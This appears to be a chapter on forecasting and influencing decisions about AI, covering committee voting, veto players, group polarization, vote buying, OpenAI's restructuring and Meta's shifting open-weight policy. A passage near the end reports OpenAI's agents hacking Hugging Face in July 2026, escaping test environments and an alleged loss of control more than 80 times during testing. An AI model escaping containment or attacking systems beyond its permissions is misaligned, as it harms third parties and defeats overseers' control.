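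A narrower spread makes questions about extremes easier to predict, though the chance of landing above the midpoint stays at 50%. Suppose that when one person decides, delays follow a bell curve centered on five weeks with a standard deviation of three weeks. The chance of a delay longer than eight weeks is then 16%. If the decision instead averages the unrelated views of nine such people, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Economists have used data on companies and central banks to test whether group decisions vary less than individual ones.

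### Yes-or-no votes

A group can't average yes-or-no votes on whether to release a model, so the voting rule matters more. Suppose each person involved would approve the release with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If two people must both agree, the chance of approval is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If either can approve it alone, the chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. Sah and Stiglitz compared these two arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), calling the first a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy, and used them again in their 1991 paper on managers.

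For larger groups, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, gave the chance that a committee of *n* approves a project when it needs at least *k* votes:

P(approval) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

Here *p* is each member's chance of approving and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. A forecaster who knows the resulting probability *P* can expect a Brier score of *P*(1 − *P*), where lower is better.

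| Who must approve | Chance of approval | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Both of two people | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Either of two people | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Five of nine | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Six of nine | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| All nine | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A decision that needs five of nine votes is somewhat easier to forecast than one person's decision, but requiring a sixth vote makes it a coin toss. A forecaster who doesn't know a committee's threshold may therefore do worse than one forecasting a chief executive's decision. The score for requiring all nine votes is excellent only because nine people rarely agree. The forecasts use only the base rate and no information about the particular release, so the skill score is zero in every row.

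The result also depends heavily on the assumption that members vote independently. Members of a release committee read the same test results, which the public usually hasn't seen. Suppose half of a lab's models are safe, and each member approves a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A majority of nine then approves 99.9% of safe models and 2% of unsafe ones, so it makes far fewer mistakes than one member would. Someone who knew whether a model was safe would average a Brier score of 0.01 when predicting the committee's decision, against 0.125 if a single member decided. An outsider who didn't know would put the chance of release at 51% and average 0.25, no better than with one member deciding.

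Sah and Stiglitz assumed that members want the same thing and tell each other only "yes" or "no". Then requiring more votes blocks more bad projects but also more good ones, so the best threshold depends on the stakes. With the approval rates above, the best rule is six of nine if an unsafe release costs ten times what a safe one earns, and seven of nine if it costs a hundred times what a safe one earns. Members of real committees also discuss their decisions and may want different things.

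### Veto players on a line

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed veto-player theory to compare governments. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he asked how far policy can move from the status quo when several players who want different things must all agree. The set of policies that could replace the status quo is called its "winset."

Suppose a country's rules on testing AI models sit at 3 on a scale of strictness, and two parties must agree to any change. The first party's ideal is 5 and the second's is 8. Each accepts any policy closer to its ideal than the status quo is. The first accepts anything between 3 and 7, and the second accepts anything between 3 and 13, so any policy between 3 and 7 can pass. If a third party whose ideal is 2 must also agree, no change can pass, because that party accepts only policies between 1 and 3.

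A new party at 6 would make no difference, because it accepts everything that the parties at 5 and 8 both accept. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) calls such a party "absorbed." The number of approvals a decision needs can therefore be misleading. Under Anthropic's policy, some decisions need four approvals instead of two. If the board and the trust always want something between what the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer want, the two extra approvals change nothing.

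Even when a forecaster knows which policies can pass, the one adopted depends on who makes the proposal. The party at 5 would propose 5 and get it. The party at 8 would propose something just under 7, which the party at 5 would narrowly prefer to the status quo. *Veto Players* (2013), a chapter in the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, also explains that specific predictions require knowing who proposes and who responds.

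With a single decision maker, policy follows that person's preferences and changes when a successor has different ones. Tsebelis concluded that policy can change by a little or a lot when there are few veto players, but only by a little when there are many. A forecaster can therefore confidently rule out big changes when many veto players disagree. When one person decides, a big change is possible but may never come, so the forecaster has to know what that person wants.

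Tsebelis's American example is President Bill Clinton's health care plan, which failed, although smaller changes to health care passed later. Tsebelis also tested the claim on European labor law. *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999) found that governments with more parties, and with parties further apart, passed fewer significant laws. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, a later study by Tsebelis, found that an easy amendment procedure is necessary for significant amendments but doesn't guarantee them. The statistical model that fits this pattern lets the spread of outcomes differ between countries. Almost all countries where amending is hard make only minor amendments, while outcomes vary more where it is easy, because only some of those countries make major ones.

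Veto player theory is less useful when it isn't clear who the veto players are. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, warned that researchers who can choose the players and their preferences after the event can nearly always find a veto-player explanation. One study of pension reform found that the British government made significant concessions, although it should have been able to act freely. The study kept the veto-player explanation by dividing the British executive into separate players. Ganghof suggested that the government may instead have learned how much its plan would hurt it. Forecasters can guard against this problem by listing the veto players before the decision.

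People also find ways around a veto. In the 1980s the French president, François Mitterrand, refused to sign decrees that a hostile right-wing majority had drafted. The majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which the president couldn't veto. Veto players can trade concessions, too. Tsebelis assumed that they don't make side payments and that they give equal weight to every issue. Ganghof pointed out that without these assumptions, even many veto players could easily agree, as long as they cared about different things. In the example above, the party at 2 might accept stricter testing in return for a tax cut that its partners barely mind. A long bill such as the EU's AI Act offers many opportunities for such trades.

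### When discussion widens the spread

Both the averaging argument and the line of veto players treat people's views as fixed, but discussion changes people's minds, and not always toward the middle. Moscovici and Zavalloni described this in *The group as a polarizer of attitudes* (1969). *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) defines the effect as a group moving, after discussion, toward a more extreme point in the direction its members already leaned.

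Psychologists first found group polarization in decisions about risk. In the early 1960s James Stoner, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave management students twelve problems. One asked how likely a new company's success would have to be before someone should leave a secure job to join it. The students answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered alone again. Twelve of the thirteen groups accepted more risk than their members typically had beforehand. In their final private answers, 39% of the students had become more willing to take risks and 16% had become less willing. Later researchers found problems on which groups reliably became more cautious, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain.

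Sunstein gave two well-supported explanations for the shift. One is that people compare themselves with others. Someone who thought they were fairly bold finds that the rest of the group is just as bold, and moves further to stay bold by comparison. The other is that people respond to arguments, and a group that leans one way will mostly hear arguments for that side. Learning the others' positions without any discussion produced about half the shift.

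Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives an example in which people rate how likely a product is to meet its sales target, from 0 to 8. A group whose median is 6 before discussion usually ends at 7, and a group whose median is 3 usually ends at 2, so the gap between them grows from three points to five. Discussion therefore widens the range of outcomes for a forecaster who doesn't know which kind of group is deciding. It makes the decision easier to predict for a forecaster who knows how the members lean, because the group moves further from the point where it could go either way.

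The largest test of how this affects a group's decisions used mock juries. For *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) recruited 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, to sit on 509 juries. Exxon, which was appealing a $5 billion punitive award at the time, supported the research. Each person watched a video of one of 15 personal-injury cases and wrote down a judgment. The jury of six then had 30 minutes to agree on punitive damages in dollars, and separately decided on a punishment rating from 0 to 8.

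The juries' dollar awards had a standard deviation of $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the medians of their members' individual awards. In 21% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its harshest member had wanted beforehand. On the 0-to-8 scale, the standard deviation rose only from 2.00 to 2.37. The ratings were also much more consistent than the dollar awards when different juries judged the same cases. Differences between the cases explained almost half the variation in ratings but only 6% of the variation in dollars.

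Jury awards became more spread out mainly because discussion pushed most of them up, rather than because it was erratic. Large awards vary more than small ones whether a jury or a single person sets them. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) suggested in *Deliberating about Dollars* that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Averaging jurors' views therefore failed to make awards more predictable on a dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no familiar reference points. Discussion reduced predictability much less on a short rating scale with labels. A lab committee's yes-or-no vote on a release is probably more like the rating task, while a decision about how long to pause training or how much to spend on safeguards is closer to the dollar task.

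Discussion does not always polarize a group. Sunstein noted that the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which organizers give a varied group of citizens materials on each side of an issue, show no systematic polarization. A committee that hears from both its own safety staff and an outside critic may likewise polarize less than a mock jury does.

### Deadlock followed by a jump

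Many veto players can also produce a large change after a long period without any. The three parties that want 2, 5 and 8, for example, can pass nothing when the status quo is 3. If a minor AI accident makes each party want rules half a point stricter, the most reluctant party wants 2.5 and still refuses any tightening. If a major accident moves each party by four points, to 6, 9 and 12, any policy between 3 and 9 can pass. Rules that had not changed for years might then suddenly move by up to six points.

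A single leader who wanted 5 would have set the rules at 5 long ago, then raised them to 5.5 after the minor accident and to 9 after the major one. Policy changes more often under the leader, but its largest single move is smaller than the one the three parties might make. A forecaster who always predicts no change would do better with the three parties in most years, but much worse in the year of the major accident.

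Tsebelis argued that deadlock can also bring down a government or even a constitution, or lead judges and officials to make policy themselves. His theory therefore predicts that stable policy goes with unstable governments in parliamentary systems and unstable regimes in presidential ones. Someone forecasting only the policy would miss the risk that the government or regime falls.

Players may also change the rules for making decisions. For about two decades, the governments of the European Community customarily decided almost everything unanimously, so each one was a veto player. In 1987 the Single European Act brought in qualified majority voting, in which a large enough majority can outvote the rest. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. A forecaster who counted the vetoes in 1985 without considering whether they would last would have expected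 very little of this.

### Does stability make policy harder to adapt?

Veto-player theory implies that a system good at keeping its promises will be bad at responding to new problems. Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) disputed this in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, arguing that the theory treats each decision in isolation and leaves out what players expect to happen next.

Their simplest model has three parties that want different mixes of two public services. The three ideal mixes form a triangle with equal sides, whose length we set to 1. Economic shocks move all three ideals together. In each of two periods, two randomly chosen parties must agree on a policy, and they settle on the midpoint between their ideals. In the first period they can also lock the policy so that nobody can change it in the second.

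A party's loss is the squared distance between the policy and its ideal. If the governing parties lock the policy, each expects to lose 0.25 in the second period, plus the variance of the shock, because the policy can't adjust to it. If they leave the policy open, each has a one-in-three chance of being excluded in the second period, and its expected loss is 0.42. So they lock the policy whenever the variance of the shock is below about 0.17. If all three parties must always agree, no party risks exclusion, so none has a reason to lock the policy, and it adjusts to every shock. In this model, the system with more veto players is therefore more adaptable.

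Tommasi and colleagues also argued that players who deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate. Having more veto players can help, because anyone who breaks a bargain for a quick gain has to share that gain with more people. They compared Chile with Argentina and judged Chile's policies more credible and quicker to adjust. Across countries, they found no negative correlation between stability and adaptability after adjusting for income, region and the origin of the legal system. That evidence is weaker than the model, because both measures may partly reflect how competent a government is, which could hide a trade-off that every individual government still faces.

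Forecasters can still use the model by looking at whether the people deciding today expect to be deciding next year. Lab leaders who fear that a new board will replace them have a reason to make commitments that their successors can't easily undo, for example by writing them into the company's charter. Leaders who feel secure can leave their safety framework open to revision, so outsiders have to forecast the revisions as well as the decisions.

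## Influencing one person, a committee or a board

Analyses of votes and vetoes mostly leave out the lobbyists, customers, campaigners and officials who try to change decisions from outside. A single executive is often no easier for them to influence than a group, although people commonly assume otherwise because outsiders need to persuade only one person rather than most of a group. An outsider can sometimes sway a whole committee more easily than any one of its members, and an executive may listen to a handful of friends but to no one else.

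### Whoever writes the proposal

An outsider may be able to influence a committee's decision by persuading only the person who writes the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public spending in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending goes to a level that the law sets in advance, which may be zero.

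Suppose the status quo is 0, the median voter wants 4, the official wants 10, and each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. The median voter and everyone who wants more than 4 would rather have 7.9 than 0, so the official can propose 7.9 and win. If anyone could make a rival proposal, the result would be 4.

In general, a proposer who wants a lot can get almost 2*m* − *s*, where *m* is the median voter's ideal and *s* is the status quo. An outsider who thinks 8 is too much could persuade the median voter to want 3, or get the status quo raised to 2, and either would lower the result to 6. Having the proposal come from an official who wants only 5 would lower it to 5 without changing any voter's mind.

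Under the formula, a worse status quo also gives the proposer more power. Romer and Rosenthal's example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a new one the voters will approve, even if all of them would have preferred something cheaper. They suggested a test in Oregon, where each school district could raise a certain amount without a vote. That amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so many districts that spent little that year had a fallback of zero. If the theory is right, those districts should spend more than similar districts with a higher fallback. Romer and Rosenthal were still working on the test when they published.

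A lab's release committee could be in the same position. If it can only approve a launch with the proposed safeguards or cancel the model, it will accept weaker safeguards than if it could also choose a month's delay. An outside critic might achieve more by getting the delay added as an option than by arguing about the safeguards.

Agenda control is weaker when the decision-maker can ask for another proposal, as a chief executive usually can. But an overloaded executive who hasn't looked into the matter may accept what the staff propose, as in Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority.

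### Paying only for the decisive vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, working paper 2000, journal article 2007) showed how an outsider can win over a committee for almost nothing. Suppose three neighbors own a green space together and decide by majority vote whether to sell it. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. Each neighbor would lose, say, $10,000 from the sale, so without interference they would all vote no.

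The developer then makes each neighbor the same offer: "If you vote yes and exactly one other neighbor does too, I will pay you $10,001. Otherwise you get nothing." Each neighbor now faces these results:

| How the other two vote | If this neighbor votes no | If this neighbor votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | $0 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | $1 gain |
| Both yes | $10,000 loss | $10,000 loss |

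For each neighbor, voting yes is never worse than voting no and is slightly better in one case, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer owes nothing. If one neighbor could decide alone, the developer would have to pay that neighbor at least $10,000.

The neighbors might still vote no, since they have no reason to prefer either vote in two of the three rows. The developer can fix this by adding $1 for any yes vote that isn't decisive. Voting yes is then strictly better in every row, and the developer pays the committee $3 in total.

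The scheme works because each member has only partial control and can reason, in Dal Bó's words, that "if I don't do it then someone else will." It works for a committee of any size under any voting rule short of unanimity. It also weakens some ordinary protections against corruption. If a regulator would lose a $200,000 salary for approving a bad project, a company would have to pay about that much to get it approved. Threatening each member of a committee with the same loss doesn't raise the price, because the company can promise to compensate only members whose votes are decisive and then make sure that no vote is.

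If an outsider can do this, the committee decides as if the outsider were in charge, and it loses the averaging of views that made committees less variable. A forecaster would then do better to study the outsider than the members.

The scheme mainly requires that the developer can see how each person votes and that the neighbors believe the promises. Those promises are large, because the developer would owe $20,002 if exactly two neighbors voted yes. Suppose everyone knows all the offers and ignores any that add up to more than the developer stands to gain. Dal Bó showed that the developer can still win the vote at a trivial cost as long as that gain exceeds the combined losses of some pair of neighbors. A developer who is known to gain $25,000 could thus push through a project that costs the three neighbors $30,000 in total. The developer benefits from appearing able to pay a lot, whereas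 buyers normally want to hide how much they can pay.

Several changes to the rules raise the price:

| Arrangement | Roughly what the developer must pay |
|---|---|
| Open majority vote | $3 |
| One neighbor decides alone | $10,000 |
| Secret majority vote, so that payments can depend only on the result | $20,000 |
| Unanimity required | $30,000 |
| Open majority vote, but each yes vote costs the voter $2,000 in reputation | $6,000 |
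| The neighbors can first hold a secret majority vote on whether to require unanimity | $20,000 |

A secret vote stops an outsider from rewarding members for decisive votes, but it also stops constituents from punishing members for bad ones. Dal Bó concluded that legislatures should probably vote in public and that general elections should always be secret. Members can also protect themselves with a pact that makes anyone who votes yes pay the others, as long as the pact can be enforced. Political parties may serve a similar purpose, since they can reward and punish their own members.

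Few outsiders offer contracts like this, and bribing a legislator is a crime. But a legal promise can work the same way. An industry group might promise to campaign for any legislator who gets into trouble for casting the deciding vote, and never have to do so because the bill passes easily. At companies, outsiders rarely see how directors vote, but the chief executive is usually in the room, so the person best placed to use this method on a board is probably an insider.

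Even simple bribes get cheaper when members think the result is already settled. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a working paper, discusses the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest of the panel. Suppose a sale would cost each of three committee members between $0 and $27,000, with every amount equally likely, and only the member knows the amount. An outsider who pays only two of them for their votes would need to offer each $27,000 to be sure of winning, or $54,000 in all. Offering all three just over $8,000 each is also enough, and costs about $24,000 in all, because each member is then less likely to cast the deciding vote and so has less to lose by taking the money.

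### When someone else is bidding

All of this assumes that only one outsider is trying to influence the committee. In Tim Groseclose and James Snyder's 1996 model, which Dal Bó contrasts with the scheme above, two rivals make offers one after the other. Each pays members directly for their votes, whether or not those votes prove decisive.

Suppose a committee of nine needs five votes to pass a measure. One group wants it to pass, and a rival will spend up to $1 million to stop it. Members whom neither side pays vote no. If the first group pays only five members, the rival needs to win back one of them, so the first group must pay each of the five $1 million to be safe. If it pays all nine, the rival has to win back five, so $200,000 each is enough.

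| Members the first group pays | Members the rival must win back | Total cost to the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $5 million |
| 6 | 2 | $3 million |
| 7 | 3 | $2.3 million |
| 9 | 5 | $1.8 million |

A single executive would cost the first group $1 million, so the committee is more expensive, as is commonly believed. But under majority rule and these assumptions, a committee of any size costs at most twice as much as one person. If the measure needs all nine votes, the cost rises to $9 million, because the rival only has to win back one member to block it.

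Part of the gap between the two models comes from the kind of payment rather than the rival, since Groseclose and Snyder's buyers can't reward only decisive votes. Still, checking for a rival seems most useful to an observer. Dal Bó noted that a regulated company can often lobby its regulator more easily than consumers can, and that other interested parties may not know someone has approached the committee. A committee handling a technical question while only one company is watching could be easier to influence than a chief executive. Influencing the same committee will be much more expensive if it takes up a bill that several labs and campaign groups are fighting over.

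### Getting through to one person

Outsiders usually try to influence a chief executive or a president by talking to them rather than bribing them, so access matters most. Lobbying over US chip exports, for example, has depended heavily on who could get a meeting with the president. A person with that access may be able to change a decision in an afternoon, while everyone else may find it almost impossible to influence.

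Committees give outsiders more people to approach. If an unknown researcher has a 10% chance of getting any particular member to listen, the chance that at least one of nine listens is 61%. A single sympathetic member can ask an awkward question in the meeting or demand another option, even without a majority.

Flattery is probably more useful with one person than with a group, because a single executive gets all the credit for a decision and can look forward to it. But flattery is easy, so rivals can use it too. When everyone who gets a meeting offers praise, it may do little more than preserve access.

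The order in which an executive meets advisers can matter as well. Suppose the executive gives each new piece of advice as much weight as everything they thought before. The last adviser then has half the influence on the decision, the one before has a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. Real people are presumably less extreme, but if anything like this happens, the last adviser has a large advantage. Outsiders usually don't know who spoke last, so the decision is hard for them to forecast even though a few people can easily steer it.

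An executive who can make a decision alone can also reverse it alone. If opponents have a 10% chance each month of persuading the executive to reverse it, the chance that it survives a year is 0.9¹², or 28%. A change that needed several approvals is much less likely to be reversed, since undoing it needs those approvals too. Campaigners who win over an executive therefore have to keep the executive persuaded, or turn the decision into something harder to reverse.

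### Changing how later decisions get made

Changing the procedure a lab uses to make decisions can have a larger total effect than changing one decision, even if it shifts each decision less. Suppose campaigners raise the chance that a lab delays one launch from 0.2 to 0.6. On average, they gain 0.4 of a delay. If they instead get the lab to set up a committee that raises the chance of delay by 0.05 for each of its next 20 launches, they gain one delay on average, provided the committee lasts that long and keeps its powers.

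The attorneys general of Delaware and California changed a procedure in this way when OpenAI restructured in 2025. OpenAI had been a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business. Under its December 2024 plan, the business would have run itself, and the nonprofit would have done charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. Under state law she represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and it agreed in 2025. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the plan, counted 20 concessions in the final deal.

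It is hard to know how much of this OpenAI would have conceded anyway, but the 2024 plan suggests not much. The attorneys general were in a better position than Romer and Rosenthal's voters because they could send the proposal back, and if no deal had gone through, the nonprofit would have kept its old, stronger control. That outcome was worse for OpenAI than for them, so they could wait.

The main safety terms are in the California Department of Justice (2025) agreement with OpenAI and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee keeps its power to halt a release, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it an effective right of approval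 over the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter when the deal closed, can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as the directors.

Each requirement leaves something for OpenAI to decide:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What OpenAI still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission | Which decisions count as "safety and security" |
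| Halting a release | The committee can do it even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds | Whether to do it in any given case |
| Control of the company | The nonprofit appoints the directors and can remove them | Whether the nonprofit keeps the special shares that give it this power |
| Independence | Most of the company's directors must be independent | Who counts as independent |
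| Major changes, such as a new owner or mission | 21 days' written notice to California | Whether to go ahead, unless a court stops it |

The conditions are more durable than OpenAI's safety framework, which the company can rewrite on its own. California can take a dispute over its agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the office can hire experts to review the major changes at the nonprofit's expense. Not For Private Gain argued that because the attorneys general oversee how nonprofit directors carry out their duties, they could in principle also step in if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release.

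That would be hard to prove. The September 2024 document that defines the committee's authority isn't public. The directors who sit on both boards have to keep their two sets of duties separate. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A future attorney general could enforce the terms less eagerly or agree to end them.

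Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter has since testified that the committee formally asked for two delays. Ten months after the deal, however, a review by Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they presumably depend on the company for most of their information about it.

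The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 tested the arrangement. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both issued subpoenas, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. In November, California sued both the nonprofit and the company under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had answered the subpoenas with little beyond public information. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations, but evidently the office didn't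 get everything it wanted.

The conditions may still have affected decisions that outsiders can't see. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier incidents in which agents got out of their test environments, or whether it asked for changes. If it didn't hear about them, its right to halt a release was of no use that summer, because the hack happened during testing, before any release.

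## Decisions made by one person: Meta's open models and US export controls

OpenAI's safety decisions pass through several bodies that outsiders can try to reach. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, and in US export policy, the president can overrule the agencies that write the rules.

One view is that a sole decision-maker is easy to forecast, because forecasters have only one set of aims to study, usually with a long public record. A group may not have consistent aims. Suppose three directors are choosing between open release, paid access and no release. The first ranks them open, paid, none; the second ranks them paid, none, open; and the third ranks them none, open, paid. Two of the three prefer open to paid, two prefer paid to none, and two prefer none to open. The result depends on the order of the votes, which an outsider may not know. One person rarely has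 circular preferences like these.

The opposing view is that one person is harder to forecast, because nobody else can offset or block a change of mind. Suppose each supporter of a policy has a 5% chance each month of turning against it for good. A single executive then has a 14% chance of dropping the policy within three months. A committee of nine that began unanimous needs five members to turn, and if they change their minds independently, the chance of that within three months is 0.5%. After a year the chances are much closer, at 46% for the executive and 40% for the committee. The committee mostly changes later, and it gives more warning, since the first dissenters may speak up or resign.

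Some leaders also want to be hard to predict. In a 2016 campaign speech on foreign policy, Donald Trump said that the United States had to become more unpredictable.

### Who could overrule Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls more than 61% of its votes, according to an investor proposal posted by PRI, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. He has this control because he owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Holders of 1.76 billion ordinary shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in the May 2026 annual meeting, according to a filing by Meta (2026). Class B shares therefore had 66% of the votes present, and a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed would have received 34% even if every ordinary share had backed it. Shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals that day (Barchart, 2026), a result that a forecaster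 could safely have predicted months earlier.

No shareholder vote could have stopped Zuckerberg from changing Meta's policy on open models. The directors could have objected, but he can replace them.

### From Llama to Muse

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model on their own computers, and the developer can't take them back. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote a public letter in favor of doing so.

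The letter gave both commercial and idealistic reasons. Apple's restrictions on what Meta could build for phones had made Zuckerberg wary of depending on another company's platform. He wrote that Llama could become the industry standard only if Meta's models stayed open "generation after generation", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. He also argued that open software tends to be more secure, and that governments and big companies could use their greater computing power to keep small-scale misusers in check. TIME quoted Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, as replying that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent."

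Zuckerberg had left himself room to stop releasing model weights. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Meta would do so if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his letter from the year before.

Other signs that Meta might move away from open models appeared that summer. Llama 4 had disappointed many users in the spring, and Zuckerberg had since spent billions hiring researchers for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. The New York Times reported in July that Wang and others in the unit had discussed dropping Meta's most powerful open model in favor of a closed one. Meta said its position on open source was unchanged. In December, Bloomberg reported that Meta might sell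 access to its next model.

Meta launched that model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without releasing its weights. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reported that only selected partners would get a private preview of the programming interface. The same day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models too, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

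In late July Zuckerberg published an open letter and a newspaper op-ed and gave an interview, all criticizing the industry's shift toward closed AI, as The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026) described. On August 10 he published a 6,500-word essay and announced that Meta would open some models again. Fortune (2026) reported that he presented this as a way to challenge Chinese open models, which had come close to the American ones. By October Meta had a mix of terms:

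| Model | Launched | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed, with a private preview for selected partners |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open weights; small enough to run on a laptop |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Closed; more advanced than Muse Spark |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open weights under Meta's own license, free for many developers |

Muse Spark Open is a version of the updated model Muse Spark 1.2. Its license has "limited commercial terms", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), so some businesses have to pay or ask permission. Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

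### How forecastable was Meta?

Suppose someone had asked in August 2024 whether Meta's best model in April 2026 would have open weights. A forecaster who took the letter at face value and said 90% would have a Brier score of 0.81, a very poor score. One who lowered the forecast to 60% after July 2025 would have scored 0.36, and one who lowered it to 25% after the December reports would have scored 0.06. The change was hard to foresee nearly two years ahead but fairly easy to foresee four months ahead.

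Meta's return to open release was easier to predict. Zuckerberg promised it in April and argued for openness again in late July. Axios also reported the plan in April, according to its later article *Zuckerberg* (2026). The date and extent of the release were less clear. In August Meta said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the coming weeks", but the release took more than nine weeks. Meta did not open its best model, though someone who had read only the July campaign against closed AI might have expected it to.

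Zuckerberg's small qualifications were better guides to Meta's policy than his main argument. Examples are the word "careful" in 2025 and the word "some" in August 2026, when he wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models" (quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). His aims seem to have changed less than his policy did. Meta wanted independence from rivals' platforms and a leading place in AI throughout, and opening Llama served those aims in 2024. By 2026 Meta had spent far more and had reasons to charge for its best model, while giving away a slightly weaker one could still win developers from Chinese labs. A forecaster would have done better to ask when openness served Meta's aims than to ask whether Zuckerberg believed in it.

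### How steerable was Meta?

Outsiders had few ways to change the policy. Meta's flagship model in 2026 was closed, as critics of open weights had wanted, but nothing public suggests that their arguments caused it. Rivals probably had more effect by releasing good models, which campaigners can't easily do.

People inside the company may have had real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Wang ran the new unit and knew far more than Zuckerberg about what the models could do. If the report about the unit's discussions in 2025 is accurate, a handful of new employees raised the option of a closed flagship months before Meta chose it. An outsider could perhaps have influenced the decision by knowing one of them well, but probably not through a petition.

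In August 2026 Zuckerberg gave outsiders a new group to direct their arguments to, an independent committee of Meta's board that will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and audit whether releases meet them. *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026) called this a meaningful check but noted that Zuckerberg's shares let him effectively choose the board. The October announcement reports that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in Meta's own risk framework and doesn't mention the committee. The committee could matter most before a launch, when its members can ask for changes to the criteria without confronting Zuckerberg over a particular model.

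### US controls on AI chips, 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules on which AI chips American companies may sell abroad and grants licenses for exceptions. Other departments review the license applications, and the president can direct all of them.

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule. It let 18 allies buy AI chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept blocking nearly all sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes. White House security officials had pressed for the rule, which continued the administration's pattern of tightening chip controls every year since 2022. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, attacked the rule the same day. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

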